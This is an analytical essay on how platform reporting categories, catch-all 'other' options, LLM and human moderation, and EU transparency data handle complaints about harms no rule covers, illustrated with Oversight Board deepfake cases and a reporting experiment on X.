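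A model that is good at recognising the listed intents may still fail to notice when none applies. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) compared large language models with smaller, older BERT-type models on conversations between several people. The BERT models were best at detecting out-of-scope text but worst at recognising the listed intents, where a method built on DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, did best. All the large models got better at detecting out-of-scope text when the researchers shortened the list of intents, and the paper argues that long lists are a particular problem for them.

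Bluesky's move from 6 reporting reasons to 39 gave users more named options, but if the finding carries over to harms, a language model choosing from all 39 might be less likely to notice when a complaint fits none of them. The evidence is indirect, since the study dealt with conversations rather than complaints to a platform.

### Giving a model the written policy

Newer systems often give a language model the platform's written rules together with the content. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the prompt consists of an instruction, a policy and a piece of content. The model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy, and the system applies a threshold to it.

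ShieldGemma, a safety model built on Google's Gemma 2, works similarly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) explains that ShieldGemma takes one policy at a time and compares its likelihood of answering "Yes" or "No" to whether the content breaks that policy. A result above 0.5 counts as a violation. Asking about each policy separately avoids the softmax problem, because the probabilities don't have to add up to 1 across the list and the answer can be "No" every time. If the earlier classifier had scored each label separately, an impersonation score of −3 would have become a probability of about 5%, and the report would have gone unlabelled.

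Written policies are also easier to change. Mazzoni and Failla point out that a conventional classifier may need new labelled examples whenever the rules or the taxonomy change. *CoPE* (2025), written by the developers of a small moderation model of the same name, describes the model as able to apply any policy the user writes. A platform that noticed the false tributes could in principle write a rule against them and enforce it the next day.

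Someone still has to notice harms that no rule covers, and until then the model can apply only the existing rules. In Mazzoni and Failla's tests of rule enforcement, it chose between the listed rules and "No rules broken". That is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but a photo of someone's lunch and a cruel act that nobody thought to prohibit would get the same answer. The researchers also had to remove 175 sentences that broke several hate-speech policies, because the model could choose only one. Kristiana de Leon had the same trouble with Facebook's form.

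*Policy Over Purpose* also describes WildGuard, a model that checks chatbot conversations without naming a harm category. It gives three yes-or-no answers: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. A model like this could flag something that fits none of the usual categories, but a moderator would then have to work out what was wrong with it and who should deal with it.

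Even with a policy in the prompt, a category's name can influence a model's choice too much. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* looked at 34 test sets on which Jev, given only the label names, did worse than the method in the original research. On 18 of them, the main cause was a convention among the annotators that the label names did not reveal. That count is approximate, because a language model drafted the diagnoses and one of the paper's authors checked them, with only fairly good agreement. Adding definitions is the natural fix, but the paper cites evidence that Jev sometimes follows an option's name instead of its definition. For example, a policy might clearly define impersonation as pretending to be someone else, and the model might still choose "impersonation" for a man who pretends to have been someone's friend.

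*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a prompt that could help with this. After each decision, the model has to explain it in two or three sentences and quote the relevant parts of the policy. If it decides that a post needs no moderation, it has to describe the post and explain why the post doesn't meet the threshold for any category. For the false tributes, the model might write, "The account describes a friendship with a man who has died. It does not claim to be him." A platform that kept these explanations could search them later, which it couldn't usefully do with a bare "no violation." The model writes the explanation after deciding, so it may not be the real reason for the decision, but the description of the post would still be useful.

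### Human reviewers

A person who reads the complaint can recognise a wrong that no rule mentions. Whether they can do anything about it depends on their instructions. Suppose the guideline on fake accounts is a decision tree (these questions are invented, but a real guideline could take this form):

1. Does the account use another person's name or photo as its own? If yes, remove it for impersonation.
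2. Does it claim to speak on behalf of another person? If yes, remove it for impersonation.
3. Does it insult or threaten anyone? If yes, send it to the harassment team.
4. Does it ask for money or personal details? If yes, send it to the fraud team.
5. If every answer is no, select "no violation".

In the case of the man with the false tributes, the answer to each of the first four questions is no, so the reviewer correctly follows the guideline and closes the report. The decision tree has no question about problems the guideline doesn't cover. A reviewer who thinks something else is wrong can only raise it by leaving the tree and escalating the report.

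Time limits and daily targets discourage reviewers from escalating complaints that fit no category. Giving four quick answers might take 30 seconds. Explaining to a senior colleague why a friendly-looking account is upsetting a bereaved family could take ten minutes, in which the reviewer could have closed 20 other reports.

Quality scores can also encourage reviewers to select "no violation." If a supervisor checks a sample of decisions against the guideline, a reviewer who selected "no violation" gets full marks, while one who stretched the impersonation rule to help the family loses marks. That scoring is right if the goal is consistency. A company could avoid this pressure by giving credit for well-founded escalations, but it would need a way to judge them other than the existing guideline.

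Meta uses a similar standard to measure the accuracy of its decisions as a whole. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples content it has acted on and has people label each item as violating its policies or not. Sometimes two people review an item, and a third settles any disagreement. Precision is the share of actions that turn out to be correct.

If a reviewer removed the false tributes under a rule the tributes didn't break, and the removal was sampled, it would lower Meta's precision. If the reviewer closed the report and left the account up, the case could not enter the sample. The tiebreaker makes sense for measuring mistakes, but it discards some information, because when two careful people disagree about a post, the policy may be unclear or incomplete.

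### Language models at Meta

In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that the company was beginning to deploy "more advanced AI systems" in enforcement and was also using AI to help measure how common violating content is. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company first compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. People continue to write the policies, which the new systems do not change, and to make the most complex decisions.

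A later edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to "deploying LLMs to close enforcement gaps". These were gaps in catching violations of an existing rule. Prevalence figures for existing policy areas would not show a harm that no rule covers.

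The same edition reports precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one Facebook action in eleven was a mistake. In March, Meta had said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. That figure is far lower mainly because Meta calculated it as a share of everything people posted rather than of the content it acted on.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising Financial Times reporting, says that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and that the company wanted to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its policies and find 10% more actual violations. One employee told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless content and that there was too little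 oversight for such a quick rollout.

The Decoder also reports that Meta trains these models on past decisions by human reviewers. This is sensible for ordinary violations, since those decisions supply a huge number of labelled examples. But if reviewers closed complaints like the bereaved woman's because the guideline gave them no other option, those complaints will appear in the training data as "no violation", with no sign that anyone had doubts. A model could then reproduce the reviewers' decisions perfectly and still dismiss every such complaint. Comparing it with experienced reviewers wouldn't reveal the problem if they were following the same guideline.

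Meta still intends to have people handle difficult cases, but some of its staff doubt that those cases reach them. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites interviews, published by the Guardian in November, in which employees described "skeleton teams", some with only half their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people with contacts at Meta find it very hard to reach anyone who can help, especially with "a highly nuanced case". The employees spoke anonymously and may be worried about their jobs, and Meta disputes that its moderation is failing. Their accounts mostly concern posts that Meta wrongly removed, but a reviewer escalating an unusual complaint would need the same specialists.

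## How many complaints end up under "other"?

In 2025, Bluesky received 9.97 million reports and put 2.21 million of them (22.14%) in a general group it calls "other" or "uncategorized". The only larger group was misleading content, which includes spam.

Bluesky also has a residual category within harassment. Of the 1.99 million harassment reports it counted, 1.86 million were "Harassment-Other" and only about 130,000 concerned a named kind of harassment, such as hate speech or doxxing. The two residual categories together account for 4.07 million reports, about 41% of all reports.

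The real figure could be higher. Bluesky writes that spam accounts for 2.49 million of its 4.36 million reports of misleading content, and that the rest are about bots and impersonation. But the bot and impersonation reports total only about 77,000, which leaves roughly 1.8 million unexplained. If all of these were "other" kinds of misleading content, the residual share would be about 59%. They could also be old reports that Bluesky never sorted into subcategories, or there could be a mistake in the figures.

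Bluesky's totals for sexual content don't match either. The table gives 1.35 million reports and the text gives 1.52 million. The table's figure is probably right, because it fits the overall total of 9.97 million. Using the higher number would only lower the residual share from 41% to about 40%.

### Old reports on a new list

Most of these reports came in on the old six-option form, so Bluesky had to convert them to the new categories. It says it left a report uncategorised if it couldn't confidently place it. The 2.21 million therefore include reports filed under "Other" on either form and reports filed under another option on the old form that it couldn't place. Bluesky doesn't say how many there were of each.

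The harassment figure is even less useful as a count of people who found no suitable option. Much of "Harassment-Other" comes from the old form's "anti-social behaviour" option. Someone who chose that in March may have thought it described the problem well. Bluesky moved their report to "other" months later, when it could not tell whether they had meant trolling, targeted harassment or something else. Bluesky also says that much of what people report as harassment is rude but breaks no rule, so some of these reports would probably have been hard to place on any list.

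Bluesky expects the general category to shrink as people use the new form, even if the harms stay the same. It would count this as better categorisation, which would be partly true. But a person with an unusual complaint is also more likely to find a category that almost fits among 39 options than among six. If the woman with the false tributes to her brother picks "impersonation" instead of "other", the share of complaints under "other" falls, but Bluesky knows less about her complaint than if she had picked "other".

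The uncategorised share can also change for reasons unrelated to the category list. In October, Bluesky began hiding toxic replies behind an extra click, and daily reports of anti-social behaviour fell by about 79%, which means fewer reports in "Harassment-Other". More spam reports would also lower the share, because they add to the total but not to either residual group. Without the 2.49 million spam reports, the uncategorised share for 2025 would be about 30%.

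Bluesky gives an uncategorised share of 28.74% for direct messages, but the table behind that figure covers only 47,221 reports. Elsewhere, Bluesky counts 134,951 reports about direct messages, and it doesn't explain why the table leaves out about two thirds of them. The figure therefore may not mean that private conversations produce more complaints that are hard to classify.

### The EU's common template

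The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law from 2022, requires online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Companies used to choose their own formats for these reports, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template. The largest platforms published their first reports using the template in early 2026, covering the second half of 2025.

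The Swedish provider GlobalConnect (2026) reproduces the template's list of categories in its report. Fourteen of the seventeen main categories name a type of harm, such as cyber violence or scams. The other three are "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", illegal content whose type a public authority did not specify, and alleged illegal content whose type the notifier did not specify. The first fifteen categories each have a subcategory for anything "not captured by any other sub-category", and the template has a text field for describing it.

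When a notice doesn't state what kind of illegal content it concerns, the platform can put it in a separate category instead of guessing. This is better than a single "other" category because it separates people who left the type blank from people who described something the list doesn't cover. A complaint about the false tributes could still end up in several places. It would count as unspecified if the woman named no type of illegality, or as scams and fraud if she called the tributes impersonation, since the template puts impersonation there.

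The template should make it easy to compare how often this happens on different platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight very large platforms (those with more than 45 million users in the EU). They compared the number of actions each platform reported taking after users' notices of illegal content with the number in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, which should be roughly the same.

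| Platform | Actions after users' notices, platform's report | Same, EU database |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 |
| X | 388,095 | None |
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 |

Trujillo and colleagues do not divide these totals of actions by category, so the totals don't give a residual share for any platform. Snapchat's two counts also differ by a factor of almost 600, so any share could vary greatly depending on which count was used to calculate it. The detailed figures should be in the platforms' data files. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish page for Snapchat's report, lists a separate file for notices.

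Another problem with comparing companies is that they don't all count the same thing. Mozilla's *2025 Transparency Reports* (2026) explains that its DSA report includes worldwide figures for copyright notices because Mozilla doesn't track those by country.

Facebook does have a published figure for "Other", from before the new template. In an August 2025 report, Meta (2025) listed 1,965 orders from public authorities in the EU to act against illegal content on Facebook, and classed 483 of them, about 25%, as "Other". Meta said 47 of the 483 were there because a logging error had lost the type of illegality. The officials who issued the orders presumably knew which law they were applying, so the size of the "Other" row probably reflects Meta's categories more than vagueness in the orders. Several of the named rows, such as "Hateful Conduct" and "Violence and Incitement", look like Meta's own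 policy areas, which would not cover every offence in 27 countries' laws.

A report can also show no complaints under "other" because it has no such category. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, divided the 120 notices of illegal content it received in the EU in the second half of 2025 among 13 named types, with no row for "other". Some of the 120 probably didn't fit neatly. The list has no row for defamation, for example, so a notice about a defamatory post would have had to go under something like harassment or privacy.

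### The EU database of decisions

The EU's DSA Transparency Database holds a "statement of reasons" for each restriction a platform imposes, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023) counted 1.49 billion statements from the database's first 100 days. The eight platforms in the 2026 study submitted 630 million in the second half of 2025.

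Writers on the database often report that more than 99% of decisions rest on platforms' own terms and conditions. According to Agence Europe, the European Commission gave a figure of 99% for the first half of 2025, and researchers had earlier estimated over 99.8%. These figures describe the ground of the decision (the law or the platform's terms), which each statement records in a separate field from the category of harm. If Facebook removes a post under its own rule against hate speech, the ground is its terms, while the category can still be illegal or harmful speech. The figures therefore don't measure how many decisions fall into the residual category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

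In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) sometimes conflate the two, but their study is still useful because it examines the categories themselves. They split 447 policy documents from 31 large services into passages and used GPT-4.1 to match each passage to the database's categories. Of the 6,225 matches, 1,330 (21.4%) were to "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", more than to any named harm.

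That 21.4% is a share of matches to written rules, so the share of decisions could be very different. The figure is also probably too high. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 75 passages by hand and agreed with only 12% of the model's matches to this category, mostly choosing a named harm instead. She was the only labeller, so the disagreement could be partly her own error.

The subcategories of "Other violation" include nudity, adult sexual material, age restrictions, and goods that the platform doesn't allow. These are some of the most familiar subjects in moderation, and a few of them overlap with named categories such as the protection of minors. As Ranucci and colleagues point out, every breach of a platform's rules also violates its terms, so "Other violation" always applies. A platform could therefore record thousands of removed nude photos in this category without having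 received any unusual complaints.

The "other" category also includes breaches of rules that aren't about harm. Platforms require sellers to verify their identity and advertisers to use certain formats, and none of the fourteen named harms covers a failure to do so. The named harms fit some services worse than others. Wikipedia's terms, for example, matched only two.

Trujillo and colleagues found a similar problem in the database's field for the type of content. More than 75% of Meta's statements give the type as "other", and all of these concern accounts. Pinterest uses "other" for everything, almost always with the explanation "Pin", because the database has no option for pins.

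Trujillo and colleagues report that earlier studies found extensive use of generic categories, and they chart how platforms' own-initiative actions divide among categories, but their text doesn't give the share of decisions that fall under catch-all categories of harm. Even an exact share would reveal little about complaints. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) explains that platforms' duty to submit a statement applies to restrictions on users. If a moderator reads the woman's complaint about the false tributes and closes it because no rule applies, the platform has restricted no one and doesn't have to submit a statement. The database is therefore especially likely to omit complaints that would reveal a missing category.

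The free text in the database might not help much either. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci looked at it briefly and left it out of their analysis because they found it uninformative for their questions. The platform writes that text, so it wouldn't contain the user's own account of what was wrong.

### What the size of the "other" pile leaves out

Even if a platform had none of these data problems, and 22% of its users picked "other" on a form that never changed, that wouldn't mean 22% of complaints fit no category.

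Some users who chose "other" would have clicked it carelessly or to avoid reading the menu. Others would have had a complaint that belonged in a named category but not recognised the name, like the people PEN America interviewed who thought "bullying" had to mean repeated attacks. The number of complaints filed under "other" therefore overstates how many fit none of the named categories.

A count of "other" misses some complaints that fit none of the listed categories. In 2011, Facebook users filed their photo reports under pornography and violence, so a count of "other" would have missed nearly all of them. A classifier can also assign a named label to most complaints about an unlisted harm. People who give up before submitting a complaint don't appear in any category.

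A named category can also be so vague that almost any complaint fits it. SWGfL's *Report Harmful Content*, a summary of 1,302 cases that a British helpline handled in 2025, counts "boundary-crossing online behaviour" among privacy violations. That may be sensible, but another organisation could easily have put the same cases under "other".

These errors go in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The true share could be far below 22% or above it.

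### How an audit could measure the true share

A platform could find out by reading a random sample of reports from every category, including the named ones. Let $r$ be the share of reports in residual categories, $a$ the fraction of those that really fit no named category, and $b$ the fraction of all other reports that fit none. The true share among the reports received is then

$$s = ra + (1 - r)b.$$

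With Bluesky's 22% for $r$, and invented values of 10% for $a$ and 2% for $b$, the true share of complaints that fit no category is 3.8%. About two fifths of those complaints are filed under named categories. Only 2% of the reports there are misplaced, but the named categories receive far more reports than "other" does. If $b$ were 5%, the true share would be 6.1%, and most of the complaints that fit no category would be filed under named ones. An audit that read only the "other" reports would miss the complaints filed under named categories.

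With these values, a sample of about 900 residual reports and 3,000 named ones would be enough to estimate the true share to within roughly 0.6 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. If two people each spent five minutes on every report, the review would take about 650 hours in total, or four months of one person's time. That is a small amount of work for a company that handles millions of reports a year.

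The reviewers should see the post, the free text and the full list of categories, but not the reason the user picked, which could influence them. For each report they would decide:

- whether there is a genuine complaint at all, or just a mistaken click
- which named category covers it, if any
- what the problem is, in a sentence of their own, if no category does

The sample would have to include reports that moderators closed without action, which Meta's precision checks leave out.

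The audit should publish how often two reviewers disagree about whether a category fits, because users and moderators probably disagree about the same complaints. For example, one reviewer might think the false tributes are impersonation while the other thinks they fit no category.

Several reports can be about the same problem. In 2025, 72.9% of the accounts that Bluesky users reported received more than one report. A single argument that attracts 5,000 "other" reports could make a gap in the list look much more common than it is. The audit should therefore also give the share of reported accounts or posts with at least one complaint that fits no category.

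A sample of reports leaves out complaints that people never sent. About 1.24 million people, or 3% of Bluesky's users, reported something in 2025. Most of the rest presumably had nothing to report, but some may have opened the form and found no suitable option. To estimate how many, Bluesky would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who had never reported anything, and ask what they had wanted to complain about and what they did. It could also count how often people open the form and leave without submitting it, but that count couldn't separate people who found no suitable category from people who decided the post wasn't so bad.

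## When is a complaint dropped, and when is it filed under a neighbouring harm?

A complaint about an unlisted harm can still succeed if the conduct also breaks a rule against something else. If the stranger who posted the false tributes had used the dead man's name as his own, the man's sister could have had the account taken down for impersonation, even if that wasn't her main objection. If there is no overlap, or nobody reads the complaint, the platform drops it.

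Each category has its own test for a violation and may have its own rules about evidence and who can complain, so the same complaint can fail under one category and pass under another. The category also affects which moderator sees the report, and it can change how soon anyone looks at it and what the platform does afterwards.

A well-documented example is an Instagram video that came before the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts and make recommendations that the company has to respond to.

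### An eight-second video

The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns an eight-second video that an Instagram user posted in September 2025. In it, a woman moves around and adjusts her tight dress, and a few frames show her underwear. A day later, one of Meta's automated systems for finding harmful posts that are likely to spread flagged the video, but Meta did not prioritize it for human review. A few days later, two users reported it for pornography, but no reviewer looked at their reports. One of them appealed, and after no reviewer looked at the appeal either, went to the Board.

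That user told the Board that the video was AI-generated and imitated a friend without her consent. The friend, who was not a public figure, had already closed her account, but the person who posted the video kept making sexualised content with her image.

Meta's specialists reviewed the video only when the Board raised the case. They decided it broke no rule but restricted it to adult viewers. According to Meta's page *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), the Board announced the case on 12 February 2026 and overruled Meta on 23 June. By then the video was about nine months old.

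The friend's complaint was that somebody had fabricated a video of a real woman. The category "pornography" includes none of that, just as it gave no useful information about the unflattering photos on Facebook in 2011. Meta later told the Board that it had received no indication, such as a user report, that the woman was "a real person". Two people had reported the video, but a report for pornography doesn't indicate whether the person on screen is real.

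The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*, a comment that draws on current and former trust-and-safety staff, instead states that several users had explicitly reported the video as a non-consensual AI impersonation. The Board's version is probably more reliable, because the Board could question Meta. If the institute is right, the case is worse for Meta, because even accurately described complaints went unread.

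### Three policies and a gap between them

The institute also wrote that Meta had judged the video only as adult nudity. By the time Meta answered the Board's questions, though, it had considered three policies and thought the video did not meet the criteria of any of them, for a different reason in each case.

| Policy | What breaks the rule | Evidence about consent | What Meta thought was missing |
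|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity | Adult nudity, or a video focused on intimate parts of someone who doesn't know about the recording | Not needed for nudity | Apparently nudity, since she was clothed |
| Adult Sexual Exploitation | A private, non-commercial image of someone nearly nude, in a suggestive pose or engaged in sexual activity, shared without consent | A report from the person depicted, a vengeful caption or comment, or an independent source such as the police | A sign that she had not consented |
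| Bullying and Harassment | "Derogatory sexualized photoshop": a real person's face or head on a sexually explicit or suggestively posed body | Not needed | Near nudity, or a pose on Meta's list of suggestive ones |

Meta defines near nudity in two ways. Under the exploitation policy, it includes a woman in lingerie in a private setting, and Meta agreed that this woman met that definition. She didn't meet the definition in the other two policies, which require intimate parts of the body to be partly visible behind something like an object, a digital overlay or see-through clothing.

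Meta had reasons for both definitions. Intimate images that people share to hurt someone often show that person in underwear, so a narrow definition in the exploitation policy would miss them. A broad definition in the nudity policy would remove many harmless pictures. But the exploitation policy, which used the broad definition, required evidence about consent, while the policies that didn't require it used the narrow one. The video didn't show enough to meet the narrow definition, and it came with too little evidence about consent for the exploitation policy to apply.

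Meta restricted the video to adults because its nudity policy requires this for images that focus on the crotch, buttocks or breasts. The rule is a sensible way to keep sexual material away from children, but the friend wanted to protect the woman. The Integrity Institute objected that the harm to her "persists regardless of the viewer's age". Meta had treated the complaint as one about nudity, so the available remedy protected viewers.

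"Impersonation" sounds closer to what the friend meant, and Meta lets third parties report it. However, Meta's impersonation policy covers accounts that pretend to be someone, and this was a single post. Meta told the Oversight Board that applying the policy to posts could lead it to remove too much, because people constantly post pictures of their friends without meaning to deceive anyone. It does act against impersonation in individual posts under its fraud policy, for example when a scammer uses a famous person's face, but only after escalation.

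Meta also has a rule against unwanted manipulated images, sexual or not, but the person depicted has to complain. If the stranger in the false tributes had faked a photo of himself with the dead man, no one could have made a report that counted, because the rule as Meta described it would have required the report to come from the dead man.

### Who is allowed to complain

Meta told the Board that the video would have broken the exploitation policy if the woman herself had reported it. Meta also counts a report from someone who shares the depicted person's name, presumably as a quick check that the sender is that person, but it does not count one from a friend with a different name.

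Meta told the Board that the reason for this is its scale, which makes it unable to check whether someone who claims to speak for the person in an image really does. If it accepted such claims, people could use them to get images taken down that consenting adults had chosen to share. Meta therefore relies on third parties only if they are the police, the media or organisations it already trusts.

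I would not dismiss this lightly, one might say on Meta's behalf: a jealous former partner could easily pose as a worried friend.

But this is an argument against removing a post on a stranger's word, and it doesn't explain why nobody at Meta looked at the video. The Integrity Institute suggests that Meta consider a third party's claim when deciding what to review first, which would take some of the reviewers' time but wouldn't remove anything automatically.

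The institute also wants Meta to presume a lack of consent whenever a report alleges it, and to make the poster prove otherwise. Meta's objection applies directly to this proposal. In its 2024 decision on AI images of public figures, the Board rejected a similar presumption for all intimate images because it would have removed too many legitimate ones and Meta's automated tools couldn't apply it properly.

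In 2026 the Board proposed that users should be able to name "connected accounts", such as relatives or friends, that can report intimate images for them. Meta replied that it would still have to verify at scale that the reporter had the person's authority. That objection seems weaker here, because the user would have named the reporter in her own account settings. Meta would still need to check that the user was the person in the image.

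Connected accounts might not have helped the woman in the video, who had closed her account. Some Board members wanted to go further and let people with a Meta account report on behalf of someone they recognise who doesn't have one.

### The Board's decision and Meta's reply

The Oversight Board found that the video met all three conditions of the exploitation policy. The video appeared to be non-commercial and in a private setting, and the woman's clothing counted as near nudity. The Board reasoned that an AI-generated sexualised impersonation is non-consensual by default. The Board also criticised Meta for concluding that the woman wasn't real merely because she hadn't complained.

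That criticism is fair, because people often don't know such a video exists, and this woman had left the platform. But the Board's reasoning depends on the video impersonating a real person, and its evidence for that was the friend's statement, the kind of third-party claim that Meta says it can't rely on. The Board can rely on such claims more safely because it examines a few cases closely, while Meta has to write instructions for an enormous number of them.

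The Board tried to keep its new rule narrow. It asked Meta to treat signs of AI-generated sexualised impersonation, such as a caption or page title, as evidence that the person did not consent. If there were no such signs and the poster had disclosed the use of AI, Meta could conclude that the video showed an invented person.

The Board also asked for "AI-generated sexualized impersonation" to be a separate option on the ordinary reporting and appeal forms, distinct from harassment and nudity. Experts had told the Board that generic options often lead to inconsistent decisions. Meta already had a specialised form with an option for deepfake intimate images (deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of a person). The Board wrote that only residents of Texas and Florida could use this form, although Meta was extending it to the rest of the United States. The Board lists the case's location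 as Colombia, Mexico and Peru.

In September 2026, Meta marked all of the Board's new recommendations as "assessing feasibility", but said of the first that it did not believe the proposed evidence of non-consent was operationally feasible. It argued that people sometimes share AI images of themselves, and that removing these as intimate-image abuse would be disproportionate when an age limit would be enough.

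This objection applies more to a rule covering all AI-generated sexual images than to the Board's narrower one. A woman who posts an AI image of herself is not impersonating anyone, but a reviewer may have trouble telling her post from a stranger's, particularly if her account doesn't show her name.

Meta was more open to the new reporting option. It acknowledged the Board's concern that users may struggle to find the right category, and said it was working on how people classify harms in its forms generally. It would have to consider how the option fitted its existing policies and reviewer training.

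If Meta adds the option but keeps its rules on consent, a friend could choose the right category, reach a specialist and still have the complaint rejected. The specialist would read that the video was a fake of a real woman, then check for a report from her, a vengeful caption or an independent source. The new option might still help a little, since the Board expects better forms to give reviewers more evidence about the context.

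### Reports that close before anyone reads them

Two years earlier, the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) dealt with a report that had a similar outcome. The case covers two AI-generated nudes, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. A user reported the Indian woman's image on Instagram for pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too.

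Meta told the Board that a report can close automatically if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and the company's technology doesn't detect a high likelihood of a violation. This applied to every type of violation except child sexual abuse material, which shows that a category can directly affect a report's urgency. The detection condition is the main problem for a harm with no category, because software can hardly detect a likely violation of a rule that doesn't exist.

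In this case a rule did exist. After the Board took the case, Meta decided that leaving the image up had been a mistake and removed it as "derogatory sexualized photoshop" under the bullying policy. The nudity policy did not cover the image, which showed a nude woman from behind, because that policy banned close-ups of nude buttocks and the picture was not a close-up by Meta's definition. The user who reported it for pornography had therefore picked an obvious option that led to the wrong rule.

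Even the RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get such images taken down, missed the right rule. It told the Board that it had never heard of the "photoshop" rule. It had never reported an explicit AI image as bullying, and instead used the policies on nudity, child exploitation and adult sexual exploitation.

Meta's specialists had already judged a picture identical to the American woman's and put it in a bank of known violations, which the company uses to find and remove copies automatically. The Indian woman's picture went into a bank only after the Board asked why it wasn't in one. Meta explained that media reports had alerted it to the spread of the American image, and that there had been none about the Indian one. People who aren't famous can expect even less press coverage.

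Meta builds each bank around a particular policy, so an image has to break a rule before Meta can use a bank to block copies of it. If no rule covers the harm, the person affected would have to find and report every copy, probably with the same result each time.

The Board thought the location and wording of the "photoshop" rule were part of the problem. It asked Meta to move the rule from the bullying policy to the exploitation policy, replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and use a broader term than "photoshop". People post these images to gain followers or make money as well as to harass, so users may not think of them as bullying.

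Meta (2024) replied that it would find a better word than "photoshop" but wanted to keep "derogatory". It argued that reviewers can apply this rule without evidence about consent, and that requiring such evidence would narrow it. This is a reasonable point about the rule, though the Board had asked for a clearer name and hadn't asked Meta to require more evidence. Meta also explained that violations of the exploitation policy carry stricter penalties, which might be too harsh for some sexualised political commentary. The choice of category therefore affects the person who posted as well as the person who complained.

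Meta also sometimes enforces a policy too broadly. In October 2024, the Oversight Board (2024) criticised it for applying the bullying policy to a derogatory image of candidates in the US elections.

The Board repeated both requests about the wording in 2026 because Meta had not meaningfully carried out either. Meta said it was still updating the language on "photoshop", the change it had accepted in 2024.

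A complaint can also be dropped when it is filed under the right category. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake* describes an advertisement for an online game that used a manipulated video of Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer. People correctly reported it as a scam more than 50 times, but Meta left it up. The Oversight Board found that Meta's ordinary reviewers had no authority to enforce the rule against fake celebrity endorsements. The original post drew more than 600,000 views, and Meta removed it only after the Board agreed to review the case.

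The word "pornography" may not have caused the failures in 2024 and 2025, because reports under a better category might also have waited unread. To isolate the category's effect, someone would have to report the same image under two categories and compare the results.

### The same images, reported two ways

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported the same nude images to X under two different categories. They used AI to create five pictures of invented women, each nude from the waist up with her face visible, and checked that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for 50 posts in total. They then reported the posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity and those from the other five as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law.

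The two messages began almost identically. Both senders said they did not consent to the post and wanted it removed, but one wrote "This is a photo of me" and the other claimed copyright in the photo.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
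| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

As written, X's nudity policy was the stricter of the two. X promised to immediately and permanently suspend the original poster of such images, but in the experiment the accounts reported for nudity didn't even receive a notice.

The forms also required different evidence. A copyright complaint needed a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration, while a nudity complaint needed official identification instead. X sends the details of a copyright complaint, including the complainant's name and address, to the person who posted the image, which could be dangerous for somebody whose former partner is posting nude pictures of her.

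Reporting the picture under copyright, though the wrong category, worked very well in this experiment, but only some of the people who need that route could honestly use it. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman can claim it if she took the picture herself but usually not if her partner took it.

Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. The DMCA required platforms to remove infringing material promptly, and no comparable federal law then covered intimate images. This is probably the main reason, but the experiment compared two complete procedures, so it can't separate the effect of the legal duty from the effects of the forms, the staff who handled them, or the longer message that a copyright complaint required (a brief one had failed in a trial run). The invented women also had no real official ID, which may have counted against the nudity reports.

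X removed all the pictures of the same woman within minutes of one another, so the 25 copyright reports may amount to only about five separate decisions. Even so, five removals against none would be hard to attribute to chance. The posts came from new accounts and averaged about eight views, so the result might not apply to an image that is spreading quickly. The study also covered only one platform, in one year.

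The Take It Down Act, a US law of 2025, now requires platforms to let people report intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, and to remove them by a fixed deadline. The news site Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the requirement took effect on 19 May 2026. It found some way to report such images on all but Apple's App Store.

X now lets users report content under the Act after they select "Private or non consensual content", though it helps to know the law's name. Bluesky users have to choose "Adult content" and then "Adult deepfake content". Indicator found no option specifically for deepfakes in the Snapchat app. People still have to guess which broad category contains their problem.

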